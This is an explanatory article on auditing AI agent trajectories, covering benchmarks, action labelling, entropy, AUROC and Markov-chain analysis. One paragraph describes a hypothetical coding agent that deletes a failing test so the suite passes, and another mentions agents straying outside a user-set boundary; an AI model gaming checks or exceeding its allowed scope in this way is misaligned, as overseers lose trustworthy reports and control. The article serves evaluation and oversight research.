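# Auditing the Trajectories of AI Agents: Measuring Coherence and Rationality from Action Sequences

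## What is an agent trajectory, and what would make it coherent or rational?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task by taking actions and reading the results. It might search a folder of code and change a file, or look up a customer's order and issue a refund. Each run leaves an ordered record of what the agent did, called a trajectory. Analysts study the trajectory to judge whether the steps form one coherent plan and whether they serve the goal in the agent's instructions. The ideas about plans come from the philosophy of action, and the measures come from information theory and statistics.

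### Agent, harness and step

A language model by itself only writes text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that turns this text into actions. It gives the model tools and instructions and runs the loop in which the model acts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that a test of "an agent" always tests the harness and the model together. The same model may well produce a different trajectory in a different harness. For this reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench, a collection of coding tasks, compare models in one minimal harness that offers only a command line. They still caution that results from versions 1 and 2 of that harness may not be comparable, because version 1 extracted the action from the model's text and version 2 has the model call a tool.

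*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) splits each step of a run into five operations. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, proposes an action, checks the proposal (for instance, against the format a tool accepts) and executes it. The action changes the environment and the memory, and the next step starts from there. The loop stops when the model submits its work. It can also stop when the run hits a limit on steps, time or cost (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Runs take from a handful of steps to thousands. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), seven leading models attempted 100 difficult coding tasks, and the median run took 33 to 166 steps, depending on the model.

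In symbols, a trajectory of $T$ steps is

$$(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_T, o_T, y)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what came back, and $y$ is how the run ended.

For example, Django, a Python framework for building websites, used to accept usernames that ended in a line break. The pattern that checked each name ended in `$`, which also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. This change has to be made in two validators, one for plain ASCII names and one for names in any alphabet. Both the bug and the fix appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The run below is invented but ordinary.

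| Step | Action type | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | Look for "UsernameValidator" | Two validators, both in `validators.py` |
| 2 | read | Open the ASCII validator | Its pattern ends in `$` |
| 3 | edit | Replace `$` with `\Z` | File saved |
| 4 | test | Try a name with a line break on both validators | ASCII refuses it, Unicode accepts it |
| 5 | read | Open the Unicode validator | The same pattern |
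| 6 | edit | Make the same replacement | File saved |
| 7 | test | Repeat the check and run the existing tests | Everything passes |
| 8 | submit | Hand in the change | Run ends |

Much trajectory analysis works on the "action type" column alone: search, read, edit, test, read, edit, test, submit.

### What an outcome metric keeps and what it throws away

An outcome metric is a score that depends only on $y$. The most common is the success rate, the share of runs that end in the right state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

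A success rate is easy to compute and leaves the agent free to find its own route, but it ignores everything between the instruction and the final state. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project's history both score zero. The score is a poor guide even to the length of a run, since Pigott found little relation between the number of steps a model took and how well it did.

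Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success that depended on a lucky shortcut may not survive a small change in the environment. They are answering the objection that any success should count and that evaluators shouldn't prescribe how an agent achieves it. Their answer seems right, at least for anyone who plans to use the agent.

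### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on agent trajectories comes from two collections of tasks. The older, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives a bug report or a request for a change, along with the code as it stood before the change was made. The agent's code must then pass tests that the agent never sees, including some that the old code failed and others that it passed. The best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems.

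Some of those problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The top score on this subset had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI's reviewers had closely examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. The most common defect was a test that rejected correct repairs because they differed from the original in some unimportant detail. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). It did so after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

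SWE-bench Verified is still a useful source of trajectories because its leaderboard has begun to release logs along with scores. But its defects carry over into the analysis. A run labeled "failed" may contain a valid repair. Models may also have memorized the repairs. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, could recite the repair for the username bug, including the line numbers, from only the task's identifier. An agent built on such a model could go straight to the right line, which would look like excellent planning in a trajectory.

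In the other benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent acts as a customer-service worker in 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has tools that read and change a database, and a policy document that it must follow. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score therefore depends on the agent's messages as well as the final state of the database, but not on its lookups or their order.

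Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 even if it breaks the policy by issuing the return without first asking the customer to confirm. Kirgis and colleagues also found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks, including ambiguous instructions to the customer and "correct" answers that contradicted the policy. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents of this kind, describes the main addition in τ²-bench, a later version, as a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools. Sierra, the company that created the series, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026 with corrections to the older tasks and a new banking domain. Sierra reports that some models take nine times as long as others with similar accuracy, a difference that success rates don't show.

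### Coherence is one thing, rationality another

Coherence is how well the steps of a run fit together as parts of one plan. Rationality is how well the actions serve a stated goal, given what the agent could know at the time. People tend to confuse the two because a good run has both.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives three conditions for coherence. In his example, he intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not yet decided how to get to the airport.

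- **Consistency.** His plans must agree with one another and with his beliefs. The afternoon limousine is out, because he is meeting an old friend that afternoon.
- **Means-end coherence.** He must fill in the means by the time he needs them. The choice between cab and bus can stay open for a while, but not past the hour when he has to leave.
- **Stability.** Once he has settled on something, he does not normally reopen the question unless something relevant changes. A planner who reconsidered all the time would lose the benefit of having planned.

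All three apply to coding runs. An agent that deletes a function and later writes code that calls it violates consistency. One that sets out to run the tests but never installs the program that runs them violates means-end coherence. One that switches back and forth between two repairs without new information violates stability.

Stability is the hardest of these to judge fairly. Bratman holds that a planner who learns that an action is impossible must reconsider it, so an agent that repeats a command after the reply "no such file" is plainly at fault. Other new information doesn't create the same obligation. If theatre tickets cost more than expected, a person can reasonably go in anyway, even if they would have chosen the concert after reconsidering, because reconsidering takes time and disrupts other plans. An auditor who counts every missed improvement as a lapse is therefore too strict.

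Bratman's later *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) presents all three conditions as norms of rationality. Auditors of trajectories need a narrower use of that word, one that brings in the goal. Donald Davidson's account of acting for a reason provides it. In the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a person acts for a reason when they favour actions of a certain kind and believe that this action is of that kind. So there are three things to fit together: the action, the belief and the goal. (Davidson later saw that his account left out intentions for the future, and those are Bratman's subject.)

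It is easy to forget that whether an action is rational depends on what the agent believed when it acted. If a fault report names the wrong file, an agent that opens that file first wastes a step but acts rationally. Rationality also depends on the agent's goal. Benchmarks state the goal in the task text, but judging rationality is much harder when nobody has stated the goal.

Now suppose that Django's test suite already contains a test that fails because of the username fault. An agent reads the report, finds that test, deletes it, runs the suite, sees everything pass and submits. The run is coherent because each step prepares for the next and none conflicts with another. It is also irrational, because the report the agent read asked for a repair, and the validator still accepts the line break.

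A second agent edits the ASCII pattern, undoes the edit, starts to change the sign-up form, undoes that too, and runs the same failing test three times without changing anything in between. Then it makes both replacements and submits without checking them. The hidden tests pass, so on SWE-bench Verified this run gets the same score as the tidy run in the table. Only a comparison with an expected order of work can show how often successes happen this way. Scores can also understate how well an agent did. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

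These verdicts rest on observable actions, whereas Bratman was writing about intentions, which are states of mind. Many logs also include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted, and Kirgis and colleagues value that text highly because signs of intent often appear there first. Analysis of action sequences excludes this text, along with the separate question of whether the written reasons match the computation inside the model. It therefore cannot distinguish an agent that worked out the repair from one that remembered it if both took the same actions. Saying that a run shows a "plan" means that its actions come in the order a plan would give them.

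### Entropy and AUROC

Two measures recur in work on trajectories. Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits. If the possible results have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none. Four equally likely results have an entropy of 2 bits. The same calculation applies to actions. If an agent that has just made an edit runs a test nine times in ten and otherwise reads a file, the uncertainty about its next action is about 0.47 bits. Low entropy is not good in itself, since an agent that repeats one useless command forever has an entropy of zero.

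AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates failed runs from successful ones. It is the chance that the score ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the score is the number of steps, three failed runs took 40, 25 and 12 steps, and three successful runs took 20, 15 and 8. The failed run is longer in seven of the nine possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

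AUROC does not depend on how common failure is, so it can mislead when failures are rare. For example, an alarm might catch 80% of failed runs and also go off on 20% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, four in five of its alarms are right, but if one run in twenty fails, only about one in six is. Wrong pass/fail labels also distort AUROC. When a test on SWE-bench Verified rejects a correct repair, the run counts as a failure, and a measure that rightly rated the run as sound gets a lower AUROC.

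## How is a raw log turned into a sequence of actions?

A raw log holds commands, file contents, error messages and the model's own text. An analyst can't compute entropy from it without first deciding what counts as one action and which actions count as the same.

These decisions change the results even when the agent's behavior is the same. In the username run from the previous section, the eight steps are one search, two reads, two edits, two tests and one submission, which gives five action types and an entropy of 2.25 bits. If the analyst merges searching and reading into one type, the entropy drops to 1.91 bits. If the harness offers only a command line and the analyst labels each step by the tool the agent used, all eight steps become "command" and the entropy is zero.

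Entropy is also harder to compare between studies that use different numbers of categories. With $K$ categories, entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 2 bits for four categories and about 4.9 bits for 29. A value of 2.5 bits, about half the maximum for 29 categories, is impossible with four.

### What counts as one step

Some analysts treat every message as a step, including replies from tools and users. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) does this for twelve datasets of agent runs. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), which describes a system for sorting and searching millions of steps, instead treats a tool call and its output as a single step when analysing one large benchmark.

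Suppose an agent always chooses between two equally likely actions, and every action brings a reply. If only actions count as steps, the uncertainty about the next step is 1 bit. If replies count too, the uncertainty averages half a bit, because every second step is certain to be a reply, even though the agent's choices are no more predictable. And if all replies share one label, a table of which step follows which will show replies following edits and tests following replies, but not how often an edit leads to a test.

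An agent can pack several actions into one message, such as a single command line that searches the code and then runs the tests. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits such commands into their parts before labelling them. This seems better for judging plans, because otherwise a step can have two purposes but only one label.

### How many categories

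Cho and colleagues' datasets have between 6 and 42 categories. With 42 categories, a table of which category follows which has 1,764 cells, but a run of 100 steps contains only 99 transitions. An analyst who uses fine categories therefore has to pool many runs, while coarse categories hide differences between actions.

To test how much the number of categories matters, Cho and colleagues predicted failed runs again, using labels that record only who sent each message. For runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, this cut the categories from 18 to 2, but the AUROC changed only from 0.659 to 0.663. In another coding dataset, the categories fell from 9 to 4 and the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.688. The finer labels did at least as well as the coarse ones on ten of the twelve datasets, but they raised the AUROC by 0.05 or more on only four. In those four, the gains ranged from 0.05 to 0.20, and the coarse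 labels left three or fewer categories.

Three of those four are the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, where the coarse labels don't distinguish looking up an order from refunding it. The fourth, a collection of phone-app runs called GUI-Odyssey, should count for little. Its runs end with an action named either COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, so the finer labels reveal the outcome.

This supports robustness less than it first appears to. Cho and colleagues define four levels of detail, but in the two coding datasets three of the levels produce the same categories, so the test compares only two labellings, one coarse and one fine. Run length alone gives an AUROC of 0.659 on the SWE-agent runs, so the scores that barely changed may mostly reflect length. Stable predictions also don't make the labels interchangeable, because with only two categories nobody can tell whether an agent tested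 its repair.

### Tool, purpose or subject

The easiest way to categorize actions is by tool name, because the log already contains it. This works well in customer service, where each tool has one function. Coding agents, however, do much of their work through a general command line. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTLENS* that giving all terminal commands the same label put 70–80% of the states in their reference graphs into one category.

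The alternatives are to label a step by its purpose (what the agent is trying to do) or by its subject (what the material is about). Dar labeled the same 87,140 steps both ways. The steps came from 10,515 runs in which agents built on four models judged whether security warnings were real or false alarms. A scanning program had produced the warnings by flagging 2,737 places in various projects' code.

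Both of Dar's labellings first divide the steps by tool. One then uses text patterns to distinguish 29 behaviours, such as tracing where data comes from, reading the flagged code or recovering from an error. The other mostly uses clustering, and its 36 categories turned out to be topics such as database queries, redirects and container settings.

Using the subject labels, Dar found that all four models judged warnings about network security correctly only about a quarter of the time, but were almost always right about third-party code. (These figures exclude one project whose answer key looked doubtful.) This weakness isn't visible with the behaviour labels, which divide the same steps among reading, searching and concluding. However, the behaviour labels do show when an agent recovers from one error only to run into the next. That pattern would be lost with the subject labels, which group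 steps by what the code is about.

Judging coherence calls for labels that describe each step's purpose, since a plan is an order in which to pursue purposes. Labels that describe a step's subject are more useful for catching an agent that strays from its task. In one of Dar's cases from real use, a cluster grouped steps in which agents had investigated material outside a boundary set by the user, although the runs had still completed their tasks.

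### Assigning the labels

Dar ranks four labelling methods by cost but gives no prices or error rates. The table adds tool names for comparison, and its last column draws on several studies.

| Method | Cost per step | Steps that get a label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | None | All | Merges every use of a general tool |
| Text rules | None | Those that match a rule | Misread negation and unusual wording |
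| Clustering | Low | All | May group by topic when the analyst wants purpose |
| Decision model | Medium | All, apart from doubtful cases | Little tested so far |
| Generative model | High | All | Too expensive for very large logs |

A text rule assigns a category to any step that contains a certain pattern. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they ignore what a sentence means. Dar describes a rule meant to find steps where the agent concludes that some input is safe. The rule also matches a remark that a function prevents only one kind of attack, which is nearly the opposite conclusion.

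Clustering groups the steps in a log without anyone having to think of the categories beforehand. A model first turns the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then uses the embeddings to divide the steps into groups. Each new step joins the group whose centre is nearest, even if it fits none of them well. Long blocks of code can also influence an embedding more than the few words that describe the action.

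A decision model picks from a fixed list of definitions and returns a probability with its choice, but writes no explanation. It can handle negation that a text rule gets wrong. Two of Dar's analyses needed about 6,300 such decisions in total and took a few minutes each. Dar still calls the method experimental. An analyst who changes a definition has to run the model again.

A generative model can also invent the categories. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), language models read runs in batches, describe what happens and at which step, and group the descriptions until new batches add almost nothing. The resulting categories covered 74% to 91% of the failure types that human experts had listed for three sets of tasks. They also included a failure missing from one expert list, in which the agent announces a change of plan but never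 carries it out. This is a lapse in means-end coherence, but detecting it requires the agent's text as well as its actions.

Lu and colleagues' percentages are based on another language model's judgment of whether a category appears somewhere in the list, not on whether a particular step has the right label. Sahoo and colleagues did measure how often text rules give a step the right label, for labels that depend on what the agent had done earlier.

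### Labels that depend on history

An agent that opens a test file before changing anything is probably learning how the code should behave. If it opens the file after an edit, it is more likely checking the edit. A rule that labels each step in isolation would give both actions the same label.

Liu and colleagues assign each action to one of three phases: localization (finding the fault), patching (repairing it) or validation (checking the repair). Two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently listed the phases that each tool or command could belong to, and the two researchers settled the disagreements. An action with only one possible phase gets that label. Otherwise, the label depends on whether the file involved is a test file and whether the agent has already made a repair.

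| Action | Before any repair | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Create or change an ordinary file | Repairing | Repairing |
| Create or change a test file | Locating | Checking |
| Search or read a test file (`grep`, `cat`, `find`, `ls`) | Locating | Checking |
| Search or read an ordinary file with the same commands | Locating | Locating |
| Run code or tests (`python`, `pytest`) | Locating | Checking |

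Writing a test before the repair counts as locating because programmers write such tests to reproduce a fault. Any action that fits no phase, such as submitting, is labeled "general". If the agent in the username run works through these commands, its phases are locate, locate, repair, check, locate, repair, check, general.

AgentLens, the system that Sahoo and colleagues built for scoring coding runs, has four phases: exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning steps). Its rules also take history into account, so reading a file that the agent has already edited counts as verification. But commands such as `grep` and `cat` always count as exploration, on the grounds that they only gather information. If an agent uses `cat` on a test file after a repair, AgentLens therefore labels the step as exploration, while Liu and colleagues' rules label it as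 checking.

A step's label can depend on how the agent opens a file. In step 5 of the username run, the agent returns to `validators.py`, which it has already edited, to look at the second validator. AgentLens labels this step exploration if the agent types `cat`, but verification if it uses a dedicated file-reading tool. Any measure that counts returns from verification to exploration will count one in the first case and none in the second. Sahoo and colleagues tested their rules only on runs from one harness, OpenHands, and they caution that other harnesses may need different rules before anyone compares scores.

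### How reliable are the labels?

To test whether people can agree on these phases at all, Sahoo and colleagues gave 200 steps to seven annotators: five software engineers and two language models. Agreement was 96%. Some of that would happen by chance, since more than half the steps are exploration, so they also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

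Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if annotators picked labels at random in the same overall proportions. The annotators reached a consensus on 192 steps: 108 exploration, 55 verification, 21 orchestration and 8 implementation. These counts give a $P_e$ of about 0.41, and $(0.96 - 0.41)/(1 - 0.41)$ is about 0.93, consistent with the reported value of 0.933. Perfect agreement would be 1.

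This value is high, but it describes the annotators, not the automatic labeller. The labeller matched the consensus on 93.8% of the 192 steps where the annotators reached one; the other eight steps were excluded. At an error rate of about 6%, a run of 33 steps would have about two wrong labels. Each can distort the transitions before and after it, so around four of the 32 transitions may be wrong.

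Most of the errors concern file reads after an edit. Sahoo and colleagues' breakdown by category suggests that the labeller calls too many steps verification. It missed only one of the 55 verification steps, but about one in seven of the steps it labelled as verification were something else. Such errors make agents look more careful than they are. Sahoo and colleagues instead describe the labeller as cautious about these reads, because it calls a read exploration when the annotators see a check.

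### Parsing faults that look like behaviour

All of this assumes that the log records what the agent did. The logged action usually comes from a parser, code that extracts it from the model's response. If the parser finds no action, it may fill in a default action.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) ran into this problem in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, where they had seven language models play strategic games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the first version of the paper, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot, appeared to play well and to time its defections skillfully.

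Of Kimi K2's 1,920 responses in this game, 1,498 were empty, and the parser recorded each of them as a defection. The experiment limited each response to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning. Since the other models usually cooperated, these automatic defections earned a high score. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the error when they checked the raw responses, and they withdrew the finding.

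Cooperation across all the models also seemed to decline to 76%, but among genuine responses it stayed between 89% and 95%. In an auction game, the parser's default was the theoretically optimal bid, so a model that didn't answer was recorded as bidding optimally. For some versions of a third game, the analysis code gave a bluffing rate of zero because it read a field missing from those logs. The real rates were between 58% and 67%.

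Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move as valid only if the recorded action matches one they can recover from the raw response. Auditors of agent trajectories could use the same check if the log keeps the raw responses. They should also give "no valid action" its own category. Otherwise, a model that has stopped answering may leave a long run of identical actions with an entropy near zero, which would look like a settled plan.

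A faulty tool can mislead an auditor even when the parser works. Dar describes a group of steps in which agents wrote valid search patterns, but a downstream tool silently treated them as having no matches. Each agent tried something else and often finished its task, so a single run gave little reason for suspicion. The fault was noticed only because clustering had grouped the same failed search from many runs.

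## What can be computed from a transition matrix?

A transition matrix gives the probability of each action type coming next, given the type of the current action. An analyst can use it to calculate how predictable the order of an agent's actions is. If the matrix also includes the ways a run can end, the analyst can calculate the run's chance of success and expected length.

### Building the matrix

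Take two invented runs of twelve steps, where R stands for read, E for edit and T for test:

- Run A: R R R R E T E T E T E T
- Run B: R E T R T E R R T E E T

Both runs contain four actions of each type, so their action entropy, which ignores order, is the same 1.58 bits. But in run A the agent reads four times and then alternates between editing and testing, while run B has no obvious pattern.

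To build the matrix, the analyst counts pairs of consecutive actions. The twelve steps of run A contain eleven pairs: three go from read to read, one from read to edit, four from edit to test and three from test to edit. The final test doesn't begin a pair because nothing follows it. The analyst then divides each count by the number of pairs that begin with the same action, so that every row adds up to 1.

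| Current action | A: next R | A: next E | A: next T | B: next R | B: next E | B: next T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| T | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

When there are many runs, the analyst adds up their counts before dividing. The last action of one run and the first action of the next don't count as a pair.

The zeros are a problem. In run A the agent never tests straight after reading, but that may only be because the run is short. If the analyst used this matrix to judge a new run, one read followed by a test would make the whole run "impossible". Smoothing avoids this by adding a small number $\alpha$ to every count:

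$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + \alpha}{c_i + \alpha K}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of times type $j$ followed type $i$, $c_i$ is the total for row $i$, and $K$ is the number of action types. Cho and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$. In run A, this raises the probability of a test after a read from 0 to 1/7 and lowers the probability of a test after an edit from 1 to 5/7. To map which actions can follow which, they instead delete any pair that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way to continue from the pair's first action.

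### Conditional entropy

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the next action that remains once the current one is known. Each row of the matrix has its own entropy $H_i$, and the conditional entropy is their average, weighted by how many pairs begin in each row:

$$H(\text{next} \mid \text{current}) = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}\, H_i$$

In run A, reading is the only action after which the next action is uncertain. Its row has an entropy of 0.81 bits and accounts for four of the eleven pairs, so the conditional entropy is $4/11 \times 0.81$, or about 0.30 bits. In run B, the rows for reading and editing have entropies of 1.5 bits each and the row for testing has 0.92, which gives a conditional entropy of about 1.34 bits.

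Twelve steps are far too few for a reliable estimate. Add-one smoothing adds nine imaginary pairs to the eleven observed ones. This raises run A's conditional entropy from 0.30 to 1.26 bits and run B's from 1.34 to 1.53, removing most of the difference between the runs.

Small samples also look more regular than the process that produced them. For an agent that picks one of three actions at random, the true conditional entropy is 1.58 bits, but the unsmoothed estimate averages only about 1.08 bits when the three rows contain four, four and three picks. Run B's 1.34 bits is therefore no evidence of a pattern, while Run A's 0.30 bits is evidence of one, because random picks would give a value that low less than once in 200 tries.

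Cho and colleagues found 51 different transitions in runs by SWE-agent. They calculate that if each transition occurs in at least 1% of runs, an analyst needs about 693 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing all of them. Estimating how likely a transition is takes more data than seeing it once. If the true probability is near one half, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 100 visits to the action it starts from.

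### Predictable order is not good planning

Low conditional entropy does not by itself indicate good planning. Run A looks like the work of a sensible programmer, and it has the lower conditional entropy of the two runs. But reversing it gives T E T E T E T E R R R R, which has exactly the same conditional entropy, 0.30 bits. An agent that worked in this order would make all its edits before reading anything.

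An agent that alternates forever between an edit and a failing test has a conditional entropy of zero. In Cho and colleagues' SWE-agent data, one large group of failed runs was stuck in a loop of edits, yet the conditional entropies of failed and successful runs differed by less than 0.07 bits.

High conditional entropy can be just as misleading, because an agent's next action should often depend on the result of its last one. The username run from the first section has a conditional entropy of 0.29 bits, all of it from the two tests. The first test exposed a fault, so the agent went back to reading. The second passed, so the agent submitted.

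Suppose an agent always goes back to reading after a failed test and always submits after a passed one. If half its tests pass, the row for testing has an entropy of 1 bit, although the agent follows a fixed rule. That entropy comes from the test results, but in the matrix it looks like randomness in the agent's choices. An analyst can partly correct this by splitting "test" into "test passed" and "test failed", but this leaves more categories with fewer observations of each.

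### How much history matters

A transition matrix describes behaviour as a first-order Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next action depend only on the current one. In a second-order chain, they also depend on the action before that. The earlier action could easily matter, because the purpose of a read often depends on whether an edit came before it, and a first-order matrix combines both cases into one row.

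Comparing conditional entropies on the same data can't show whether extra history helps predict the next action, because it always appears to help. In run B, knowing the last two actions reduces the uncertainty from 1.34 bits to 0.20, but most pairs of actions are followed by another action only once, so that next action looks certain.

One remedy is to test the predictions on runs that were not used to build the matrix. Dar did this for the agents that judged security warnings, using the 29 behaviour labels. Without any history, the uncertainty about the next behaviour was about 4.2 bits per step. Knowing the current behaviour reduced it to 3.3 bits, and also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits.

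A first-order matrix therefore loses little here, but the next behaviour remains hard to predict. An uncertainty of 3.3 bits is equivalent to choosing among about ten equally likely behaviours. The figure of 0.02 may understate the role of history, because many of the probabilities in a second-order model must rest on very few cases. The 29 behaviours allow 24,389 different sequences of three, but the runs average only about eight steps and the whole collection contains roughly 66,000 such sequences.

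The other common remedy is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for each probability it has to estimate. The comparison is

$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the first-order and second-order models (the natural logarithm of the probability each gives to the observed actions), and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of probabilities they are free to choose. A positive result favours the first-order model.

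With three action types, the first-order model has 6 free probabilities and the second-order model has 18. On the ten steps of run B that have two predecessors, the second-order model improves the log-likelihood from −7.98 to −1.39. Twice that improvement is 13.2, and the penalty for the 12 extra probabilities is 24. The net change is $-13.2 + 24 = 10.8$, which is positive, so by this test the improvement in fit is too small to justify the extra history.

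The penalty grows quickly with the number of categories. With 29 categories, the first-order model has 812 free probabilities and the second-order model has 23,548. In a collection the size of Dar's, the second-order model would have to improve the fit by about half a bit per step to have the lower AIC. If the first-order model has the lower AIC, the agent's actions before the most recent one may not matter, or there may be too few runs to show that they do.

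Cho and colleagues give estimates that at first seem to conflict with Dar's:

| Known steps | SWE-agent (bits) | SWE-smith (bits) | Mind2Web (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.69 |
| Last one | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Last two | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Last three | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

SWE-smith is another set of coding runs, and Mind2Web is a set of web-browsing tasks. In the SWE-agent runs, looking two steps back instead of one removes a quarter of the remaining uncertainty about the next step, far more than Dar's 0.02 bits.

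Much of the conflict comes from what counts as a step. Cho and colleagues count replies as well as actions, and replies make up 49.9% of the steps in the SWE-agent runs. When the agent is about to act, the last step is a reply and its last action is two steps back. All replies have the same label, so the third step back, another reply, adds no information, which explains why 0.80 and 0.79 are almost equal. The second step back in this table therefore corresponds to the *current* behaviour in Dar's test, where it removed about a fifth of the uncertainty. The table can't show whether the action before that matters, because that action is four steps back.

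In another experiment in the same paper, a model that used the last seven steps, which contain three actions, reduced the held-out uncertainty on SWE-agent runs to 0.69 bits per step, from 1.07 with only the last step. This is lower than the 0.80 in the table, which suggests that earlier actions help prediction a little, although the two figures come from different estimation methods.

In the Mind2Web column, the estimated conditional entropy rises from 0.74 to 0.79 when more history is included. This must be an estimation error, because true conditional entropy can never rise when more history is known. Differences of that size in this dataset are therefore weak evidence.

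Conversations show a similar pattern. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measures how much a language model's likelihood of showing a behaviour depends on whether it showed that behaviour in earlier turns. The most recent turn has by far the strongest effect, but the two before it also have a non-negligible effect.

None of this shows that agents plan only one step ahead. If an agent deletes a function and writes a call to it thirty steps later, the sequence of action types records both steps only as edits. Looking at more past action types wouldn't reveal the connection, because the labels don't record which function each edit involved.

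### Adding success and failure

To represent how a run ends, we can add success and failure to the matrix as states that a run can enter but never leave. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, call these states absorbing and the others transient. A Markov chain is absorbing if a run can reach an absorbing state from any state.

Suppose an agent has two action types, Work and Check. After Work, it repeats Work with probability 0.2, moves to Check with probability 0.7, and fails permanently with probability 0.1. After Check, it succeeds with probability 0.5 and returns to Work with probability 0.5.

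| From | To Work | To Check | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Check | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The matrix $Q$ contains only the transitions between Work and Check:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.7 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of $Q$ are the probabilities of being in each transient state after one step. Those of $Q^2$ are the probabilities after two steps, and so on. Adding up the probabilities of being in a state at each moment gives the expected number of visits to it, including the start:

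$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + Q^3 + \cdots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. To find this sum, multiply its first $n$ terms by $I - Q$. Everything cancels except $I - Q^n$. Since every run must eventually end, the chance that it is still going shrinks towards zero, and $Q^n$ shrinks with it. What remains is $(I - Q)N = I$, so

$$N = (I - Q)^{-1}.$$

Kemeny and Snell call $N$ the fundamental matrix. For this agent,

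$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.7 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.22 & 1.56 \\ 1.11 & 1.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row describes runs that start with Work. On average they contain 2.22 steps of Work and 1.56 of Check, or 3.8 steps in all. Each check has a 0.5 chance of ending in success, so the probability of success is $1.56 \times 0.5$, or 0.78. Each step of Work has a 0.1 chance of ending in failure, which gives the remaining 0.22. The same calculation on the bottom row gives a success probability of 0.89 for an agent that has reached Check.

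The same chain can be used to calculate the effect of a step limit. The agent succeeds within two steps 35% of the time, within four steps 56% of the time, and within six steps 67% of the time. A benchmark that stopped every run after four steps would report 56% for an agent that could reach 78% without a limit.

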